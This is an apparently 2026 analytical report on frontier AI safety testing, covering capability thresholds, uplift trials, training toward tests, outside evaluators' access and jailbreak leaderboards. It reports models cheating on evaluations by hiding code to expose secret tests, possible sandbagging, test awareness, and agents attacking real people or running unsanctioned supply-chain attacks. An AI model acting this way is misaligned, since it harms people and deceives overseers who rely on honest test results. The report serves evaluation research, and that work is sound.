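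Suppose strong protections would cost a company $5 million in lost sales and blocked customers, while releasing a dangerous model without them would cause $100 million of harm. A perfect test would keep the company from wasting money on protections for a harmless model or releasing a dangerous one unprotected. The test can therefore save at most the expected cost of the option that would be better without it.

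| Chance that the model is dangerous | Expected harm without strong protections | Expected waste with them | Most that a perfect test could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 million | $4.95 million | $1 million |
| 5% | $5 million | $4.75 million | $4.75 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 90% | $90 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |

A perfect trial costing $2 million would be worth running at 5 or 50 per cent, but not at 1 or 90 per cent. A real trial is worth less because it can give the wrong answer.

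The test is most valuable when the chance of harm is about 5 per cent, well below the point of greatest uncertainty about the model, because the harm is far larger than the cost of precaution. If the harm were $10 billion, strong protections would be worthwhile even if the chance were 0.05 per cent. For the worst dangers, it therefore often makes sense to add the protections first and find out later whether they were necessary.

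A company may not count the full harm, because other people would suffer most of it. If it counted only a tenth of the $100 million, it would put off the protections until the chance of danger reached a third, and it would also run different tests.

Once a company has strong protections in place, it has much less reason to find out how dangerous its model is. Anthropic acknowledges that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the needed protections are already in place. This is a sensible use of staff time, but it means the public may never get a clear answer about the model's abilities.

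### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI warned about Astra on 7 August 2026. The night before, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, it had concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

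Before it had a firm answer, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. It also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

The tests that took few resources to run had already become too easy. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks a model to write working attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the flaws or their solutions in training (contamination), so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than Sol on these and used far less text. It also found two previously unknown flaws (zero-days) and used them in an attack, which went beyond what the test was designed to measure.

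Experts then led a set of assessments, in which Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when somebody opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. On 1 September, 25 days after its first warning, OpenAI designated Astra Critical.

The published evidence doesn't quite match the definition, which calls for "many" critical systems, because it describes successful attacks on one browser and one operating system. OpenAI gave no success rate for the expert-led tests, and its announcement reports no separate findings from the agencies and outside organisations it had planned to work with. These gaps would be serious if OpenAI had used the same evidence to put Astra below the threshold, but they matter less for a decision to be careful, where a mistake would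 mainly cause delay and inconvenience. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. A Critical rating is also good advertising to customers who want help with security, so it isn't purely an admission against the company's interest.

The extra testing led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, strengthen its protections, and initially limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. OpenAI then judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. About one in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, so whether such requests succeed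 also depends on the filters and monitoring around the model.

### Anthropic's biology decisions

In May 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with automated tasks, expert red-teaming and trials that measured how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous, but it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help, so it released Opus 4 with the stronger protections that its policy then called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The numbers in the table above would often support acting on such doubt.

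By 2026, Anthropic routinely treated its best models as able to help with known weapons. The difficult question was now whether they could replace the rare experts needed for new ones. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could not replace those experts, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

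In September, Anthropic worked with Frontier Design Group on an exercise for Mythos 5.1 in which five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop fungus. Each team paired biologists with people skilled in using AI models. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

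Five teams are far too few to settle whether the model replaced rare expertise, as it appeared to. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three general ones, this would happen by chance one time in ten, because there are ten possible pairs among five teams. The specialists also may not have been among the handful of people in the world whom a weapons programme would need.

Anthropic relied more on the weaknesses that its red-teamers saw. Mythos 5.1 had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement, and it made mistakes that usually only experts caught. Its plans were optimistic, and it readily revised them when somebody challenged it. In another exercise, Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a new or enhanced agent capable of mass harm. The model contributed a lot to the design, but the raters found the plans only marginally feasible.

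Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, which differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold. Comparing a new model with the last one saves a lot of work and is reasonable when the change is small, but several small changes can add up to a large one without any single comparison causing alarm. Anthropic has also changed the standard it compares models against, since its *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for new weapons.

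In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 was also below that threshold. According to the passages of the model's system card that Mowshowitz quoted, no plan from the latest exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. That is a large increase for models released seven weeks apart, though differences between the tasks might explain part of it.

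Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance", meaning the day when someone finds a way round the models' remaining weaknesses and the models suddenly become much more useful. This criticism of the tests' ability to predict seems right. If Anthropic ran the exercise before releasing a new model whose plans scored 8 out of 10, the exercise would probably reveal the improvement. But it would not reveal a better way of using an old model that somebody discovered a month later. In the risk report, Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale as a similar limitation of its assessment of misaligned AI.

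Whether a model falls above or below the threshold matters less while the company applies strong protections anyway. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 below the upper threshold but still gave both its expanded biology safeguards. The models' capabilities without those safeguards still matter, because the safeguards would not restrict someone who stole the weights.

### What novices did in the laboratory

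Computer-based tests had given good reason for concern. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released up to April 2025 and found that OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on a difficult set of questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. The models helped substantially on eight sets of computer-based tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Neither study tested hands-on laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive.

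Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a more expensive test in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in four-hour sessions on tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a type that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Participants received safety training but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

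The main outcome was whether a person completed three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The researchers chose this outcome before the trial began, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. About 69 per cent of the people who had them managed to grow cells, compared with 55 per cent of those who didn't, a difference just short of statistical significance. The people with the models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

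The trial is good evidence against a huge effect with these models and these users, but weak evidence against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would require about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part. The trial already took over 22,000 hours of participants' time.

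There are other reasons not to treat the result as a worst case. The participants were still learning to use the models, which often gave them incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A more skilled user might have got much more out of the same models. But the trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. Its member developers benefit from a finding that the effect is small, but a funder had little room to shape the result because the assessment was blind and the researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group.

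The models available to participants included the Opus 4 series, without safety filters, so the trial partly addressed the doubt behind Anthropic's decision in May 2025. It suggests the danger from novices was smaller than the quiz scores implied, but it can't show that the protections were unnecessary. The models were also out of date by the time the results appeared in February 2026. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 seven weeks after that. Neither gap was long enough to run an eight-week trial, let alone analyse the results.

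### Testing until the model passes

Developers often test many snapshots of the same model and can change its training when they dislike the results. If a company adjusts each model until it passes the tests before releasing it, every released model will have passed, including any that learned to behave well only during tests and any deceptive model that recognised them.

Luck accounts for part of the problem. If *k* versions all fail at the same rate *p*, the chance that at least one completes *n* independent trials without failing is at most *k*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate therefore rises from about 3/*n* to about (3 + ln *k*)/*n*. With 300 trials per version, choosing among ten versions raises the bound from 1 per cent to 1.8 per cent, and choosing among a hundred raises it to 2.5 per cent. The increase is modest if the test is large.

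Training towards the test does more damage. If staff see a model lie in a particular kind of scenario and train it on similar scenarios, it may become more honest in general, or it may only learn how to behave in that kind of scenario. It would pass the test either way. After that training, the test cases would no longer represent real use, and no correction to the formula could fix that.

The objection applies mainly to tests of tendencies and safeguards. On a capability test, a developer that tests many snapshots of a model and takes the highest score is being cautious, as long as nobody has trained the model to do badly on the test.

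One reply is that developers look at more than the final test results. Anthropic bases its decisions about dangerous capabilities on both the release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots. Earlier snapshots can also help reveal tendencies such as deception, because a deceptive model would have to hide its behaviour throughout training, including when it was less skilled at hiding, and would be likely to slip at some point. This argument is fair for today's models, but it will weaken if models learn to recognise tests early in training. Anthropic also released Mythos 5.1 with published results that were worse than its predecessors' in several respects, which is hard to reconcile with a process that continued until every test looked good. The company might still have trained hard against the few tests it cared about most.

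A better answer is for some staff to keep a set of tests away from the people who train the model and run it only near the end. OpenAI applied the same principle to a capability when it tested Astra on a new set of browser flaws, since recent flaws were less likely to be in the model's training data. Human red-teamers also help, because they can change their approach when the model learns to resist the old one. However, a company could also keep adjusting the model until its red-teamers ran out of ideas.

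When a model fails a held-out test, the developer will want to know why and fix the problem, but once it uses the details for training, the test is no longer held out. The developer can tell the training team only that the model failed, which protects the test but makes the problem harder to fix, or it can keep writing new tests, which is expensive. Outsiders could judge a passing result much better if the developer also published how many versions it had tested and which tests had influenced the training.

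## What outside tests of the same models show

Having someone outside the company write and run a test is the surest way to keep it away from the people who train the model. Outsiders also gain less from a good score. Before release, though, they can test only the versions the developer gives them, for as long as it allows, and they often need its permission to publish.

### Access, time and permission

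OpenAI gave METR fairly generous access to GPT-5.6 Sol for its tests in June 2026 (METR, 2026). The access was through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on the company's own computers. METR could test the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. It could also read the raw chain of thought, the working that the model writes out before it answers. OpenAI provided both a guide to setting up its harness and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

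In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR understood informally that the teams would check only for confidential material, and it says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

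Anthropic's terms were similar when METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1. METR was unpaid and had ten business days of access, with the model's reasoning visible. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR's own tests played a supporting part in the assessment, which rested mainly on background knowledge about trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

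Anthropic then wrote in its system card that METR's external testing had produced findings "consistent with" its own view that the model's effect on AI research was in line with current trends. A good part of METR's findings rested on Anthropic's own evidence, so they are less independent than most readers would assume. METR has tested many other models and could have noticed if Anthropic's figures conflicted with its own results, which makes its work more a check on Anthropic's reasoning than a second measurement.

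Three weeks later, METR (2026) had another ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks. It said it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment. In such a case, a company can truthfully say "METR tested our model", but that doesn't support a claim that the model is below a threshold.

After a model is released, anyone with access can test it and publish the results without the developer's approval. These tests can cover models from companies that would rather not take part. However, the safeguards are switched on, which makes the model's capabilities harder to measure.

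The testers also differ in who pays them. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of a government department, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. METR is a nonprofit that takes donations. Gray Swan is a company that sells AI security. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reported that it was offering $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading developers' models. Developers have sponsored some of its earlier contests.

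None of these groups can test an unreleased model unless its developer cooperates. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and hidden goals in AI models, has also relied on OpenAI for records of how OpenAI's models reasoned. This dependence is probably a bigger problem than money, because a group that hopes to test the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer.

### What a bigger budget does to a score

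AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. When AISI let the models use 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) instead of 10 million, performance improved by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no special skill to get this improvement.

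Each tenfold increase in the token budget improved performance by about the same amount. Suppose a model completes an average of 10 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens and 15.9 with 100 million. If the trend continued, it would complete about 21.8 with a billion. A tester who could afford only 10 million tokens would accurately report 10 steps, but that result would be a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

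Small token budgets used to matter much less, because earlier models tended to get lost in long tasks or fail to recover from mistakes, and more tokens mostly meant higher costs. That began to change in November 2025. AISI, working with the security company Irregular, found that recent models could make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger, and concluded that standard tests might now be underestimating them.

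The harness also affects results. On OpenAI's own cyber ranges, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, which condenses the record of a long task while keeping what the model still needs. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI therefore asks outside testers to say whether they are measuring a model's best performance or comparing it with other models. A comparison needs the same harness for every model or a fixed set of harnesses, even if some models would do better with another. METR does this when it compares models, which makes its rankings more reliable, but some scores may understate what a model can do.

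The playbook also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success where a tester can measure success over repeated attempts. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success takes 1/*p* attempts on average and costs *c*/*p*. A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time at $50 an attempt costs $2,500 per success. An attacker using it would have an even chance of at least one success after 35 attempts ($1,750), and a 95 per cent chance after 149 ($7,450). These are small sums for a criminal who expects to extort a large company. A second model that succeeded 40 per cent of the time at $2,000 an attempt would have a success rate twenty times higher, but each success would cost $5,000, twice as much as with the first.

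This calculation can also exaggerate the danger, because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If the success rate is 2 per cent because the model always succeeds against one target in fifty and never against the others, repeating the attack on any of the others achieves nothing. Defenders may also notice the attack after a few failures. Readers could tell which case applies if the report gave the success rate for each target.

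AISI noted that its estimates for a model can change meaningfully with later checkpoints (saved versions), even without a new release. A newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts and its industrial range in 3 of 10. No model had completed the industrial range before. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts, but this gap is weak evidence that the two models differ in ability. If both had a true success rate of 45 per cent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about a quarter of such comparisons.

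### When the model cheats

A model can also get a high score by getting round the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating in cybersecurity tests, and all five tried it. The models were supposed to find hidden strings of text by exploiting security flaws, but sometimes used shortcuts or actions that the rules explicitly prohibited. GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1 per cent.

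Cheating by a model has inflated METR's headline result, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. GPT-5.4's time horizon at first appeared to be about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from cheating.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the problem was so bad that METR did not treat any of its estimates as a robust measurement. Sol cheated more than any other public model that METR had tested with the same harness. In some cases it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another it extracted the source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts:

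| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range of reliable measurement |

None of these methods is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Excluding such attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR also believes the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two careful testers could get different results from the same model.

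METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurements did not establish it.

METR was also reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misbehaviour. It reasoned that if the company can catch a model cheating and trying to hide it, it would probably catch more serious problems too. But a model with a serious plan would have more reason to hide it than a model that cuts corners on a coding task, which weakens this inference. METR would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection, and an outsider who only counts incidents could not tell whether that had happened.

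Gray Swan's tests suggest that the newest OpenAI models cheat much less on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in which an agent can take a forbidden shortcut. In one, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. These figures are compatible with the earlier findings about Sol, because Astra is a newer model and the tasks are different. Models may cheat more often on a difficult hacking test than when asked to tidy up some files.

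### When the model suspects a test

Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when it had information suggesting that a high score might lead its developer to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. The model still scored 100 per cent on both versions of one test and 99.6 per cent on another. But according to OpenAI, when Apollo reviewed records of the model's reasoning, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52 per cent of these samples, compared with 0 per cent in the comparison set.

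The correct answers are still good evidence that GPT-5.5 can do those tasks, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks. They are much weaker evidence that it never underperforms on purpose, because a model that detected signs of an honesty test might answer correctly there and still hide its abilities elsewhere.

Evaluation awareness also affects Anthropic's own audits. In its automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

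Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 2 per cent of transcripts, and the model behaves perfectly whenever awareness of the test affects its choices. All the misbehaviour then comes from the other 57 per cent of transcripts, where the rate is 2 ÷ 0.57 = 3.5 per cent. If the model would misbehave at that rate in all the transcripts without this awareness, the audit would miss a little under half of the misbehaviour. It could miss much more if the scenarios with the strongest temptations were also the easiest to recognise as tests, which seems quite likely.

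Awareness can also make behaviour look worse than it would be in real use, because a model might attack a target it believes is imaginary. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility after Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI test. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but for invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says that nothing is real. That seems sensible, since a model that readily convinces itself that its victims are imaginary is dangerous in the real world too.

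AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra changes how we should read one of OpenAI's most reassuring results. In OpenAI's honeypot tests, which tempt models to misbehave, Astra never misbehaved and GPT-5.6 Sol often did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra carried out such attacks more often than Sol or GPT-5.5 when given a cybersecurity test to complete. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through something the target relies on, such as another company's software.

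AISI tested Astra before its public release with the cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity, turned off. The result therefore shows what the model attempts, not what would get through in normal use. Language models simulated the whole environment, so the attacks could not harm anybody. Astra may have noticed that it was in a simulation, and the scenarios differed from OpenAI's, so both results could be correct. If they are, OpenAI's result of zero applies to situations like the break-in at Hugging Face, which the company had an obvious reason to work on after that incident, and does not show that Astra stays within its limits in general.

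### Do the safeguards hold?

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much it would cost to break the safeguards of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a toolkit that automatically combines known types of attack. FAR.AI used it to run several hundred thousand prompts under identical conditions, looking for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons.

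FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. For xAI's Grok 4.5, developing an attack that worked in every area FAR.AI tested cost $58, and developing one that worked only for cyberattacks cost $24. People looking for dangerous help can switch to whichever model is easiest to break, so Anthropic's strong filters do little to reduce the overall risk if that model is about as capable as Anthropic's.

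These results support Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims to have put serious work into their safeguards, but they do not show that the safeguards are secure. FAR.AI's prices assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models an expert's help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. According to the OpenAI playbook, AISI's human experts had already found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided, including in longer agentic conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer and its safeguards may be better, but an automated search that finds nothing is weak evidence that they are secure, given that skilled people succeeded against its predecessor.

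More recent results come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. The first two columns below give the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards, and the third gives the rate of cheating:

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
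| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

OpenAI's safeguards clearly did better than those on Google's model. But if attempts were independent, an attacker with a 2.9 per cent chance each time would have an even chance of success after 24 attempts and a 95 per cent chance after about 100. The tracker therefore supports a claim that Astra's safeguards stop most attacks, or are better than Gemini's, but not that they would stop an attacker who keeps trying, unless OpenAI also notices the repeated attempts and closes the account.

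Gray Swan's public contest in November involved far more people. In twelve days, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and 157,308 of those attempts (2.8 per cent) succeeded. The hardest model to break was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3 per cent, and the easiest was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4 per cent. Only 1,179 people broke a model, averaging 133 breaks each. Their attempts were far from independent, so the 3/*n* bound would be too low here. Gray Swan also has some interest in the results, because it sells protection against such attacks and its change log of 2 December lists results for a version of Nemotron under its own Cygnet name.

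Developers can choose which outside results to advertise. In September, xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) cited a test by the biotechnology company LatchBio in which Grok 4.6 did best at refusing disguised hazardous tasks while completing routine biological work. LatchBio found that the model reasoned about the purpose of an experiment rather than rejecting every task that involved a toxin. Five weeks earlier, FAR.AI had broken Grok 4.5's safeguards for $58.

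Both findings may be accurate. Grok 4.6 is newer than the model FAR.AI tested, and recognizing a dangerous experiment behind an innocent description is a different skill from resisting a jailbreak. Still, someone who read only xAI's announcement would think much better of its safeguards than someone who had also read FAR.AI's results. Repeating FAR.AI's test on Grok 4.6 would be the natural way for xAI to show that it had fixed the weaknesses.

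A count of refused requests can mislead too, because a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one of the firm's own. Safeguards can also change without any announcement. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores changed from one day to the next, which the biosecurity group takes as evidence that developers were modifying their protections. A test result may therefore not reflect a model's current protections, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

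Some outside tests barely address the strength of safeguards. When SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI models that followed GPT-5.4, the models regularly steered risky biology questions towards safer answers. But SecureBio did not systematically test whether a jailbreak could change this, and said it was uncertain how the safeguards would hold up against a highly motivated user. The GovAI report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Until there is one, "independently tested safeguards" can mean that testers asked a few straightforward questions or that experts tried hard to break the safeguards.

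### Voluntary testing in the United States

The US government has set up a voluntary framework for testing models before release, following Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The framework covers cybersecurity assessments, which measure how well a model can attack computer systems. In August, a White House official said the government had completed the framework by the order's deadline and was discussing the next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

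Government testers have one advantage over a nonprofit or a security company, which is that some of them can work with classified information. This matters most for nuclear weapons. But this framework is about hacking, so taking part would not provide evidence about whether a model can help with biological weapons or tends to deceive its users.

Because the testing is voluntary, a developer can also decline it. A company with weak safeguards has the most to lose from an official test, so the government may never see the models that most need testing. Large developers do have some reason to take part, since they want government contracts and would prefer a voluntary system to a compulsory one. AISN's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they are working with the government on "a repeatable process for future model releases".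 If a company says it took part in the framework, readers would still need to know what the testers found, and whether the company changed anything as a result, before they could judge the model.

### Out of a tester's reach

Outside testers are running out of tests that are hard enough. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. An early version of Mythos Preview had already reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the same difficulty with measuring the abilities that matter for AI research. By December, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had both beaten the hardest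 cyber range that AISI had built, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026).

This weakens reassuring claims much more than alarming ones. A model that completes a difficult attack has shown that it can. But if it completes every task the testers have, they have to estimate its limits from past trends, which would miss a sudden jump in ability, or from the developer's information.

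There are also more releases than outsiders can test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR sometimes measures models late or skips them because its capacity is limited. AISI had to pause its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents in one of its own tests acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), it needed live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access before it could resume most of its evaluations. It is harder for small groups to run realistic tests of dangerous models because the tests are dangerous too.

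New testers will find little official guidance on the hardest part of the work. *Best Practice*, published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the United States and the European Union, gives outside evaluators detailed advice on automated tests. It does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, tests of tendencies or trials that measure uplift, although it points to other guidance on some of these. Automated tests are a reasonable place to start, but the disputed claims about frontier models mostly depend on the kinds of test the document omits.

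Outsiders may also test a different version of a model from the one the developer releases. METR (2026) based its summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September observations of a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". Anthropic released the model 47 days later. METR thought that full automation of AI research was unlikely, but it referred readers to a later assessment, based on much more internal information, for a broader view. While outsiders test one snapshot, employees may already be using a stronger model that no outside tester has seen.

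Many safety claims also concern things that outsiders can't learn from a model's answers. Someone with API access can't tell whether the company monitors its internal agents properly, whether managers overruled a worried employee, or whether staff ran all the tests the safety framework requires. In discussing Sol, METR said that finding out whether models are simply getting better at evading OpenAI's monitoring would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing does not provide.

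## What comparisons and rankings of published documents show

Several groups of researchers have used published documents to check AI developers against their own promises. They list what a company promised, look for published evidence that it kept each promise, and score how well the evidence matches. Anyone can read these documents without the company's permission, so the method works even for a company that has never let an outsider test an unreleased model. Researchers can also assess every company with the same questions.

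The weakness of these comparisons is that researchers score companies' documents rather than their practices. Suppose two companies promise to monitor how their staff use new models. If one does this thoroughly but publishes nothing about it, and the other publishes a long description of a system that barely works, the second will get the better score.

### From promises to scores

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test their models for dangers and to protect them from theft. Eight more companies signed up in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all sixteen companies against these commitments.

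The commitments were too vague to mark as kept or broken, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators that quote the original wording. For example, the commitment to protect model weights became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether only the relevant staff can access the weights. A company got a point for an indicator if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team then discussed the disagreements.

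The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 per cent), ahead of Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. Apple came last with four.

OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic means very little, because the two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 combinations, or about seven for each company. Such disagreements are much less likely to explain the 21-point gap between OpenAI and Apple.

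Some of the high scores also mean little. The companies averaged 92.2 per cent on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that produce either, so they were almost certain to score well. The eight that did averaged 83.9 per cent. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other behaviour contradicted it.

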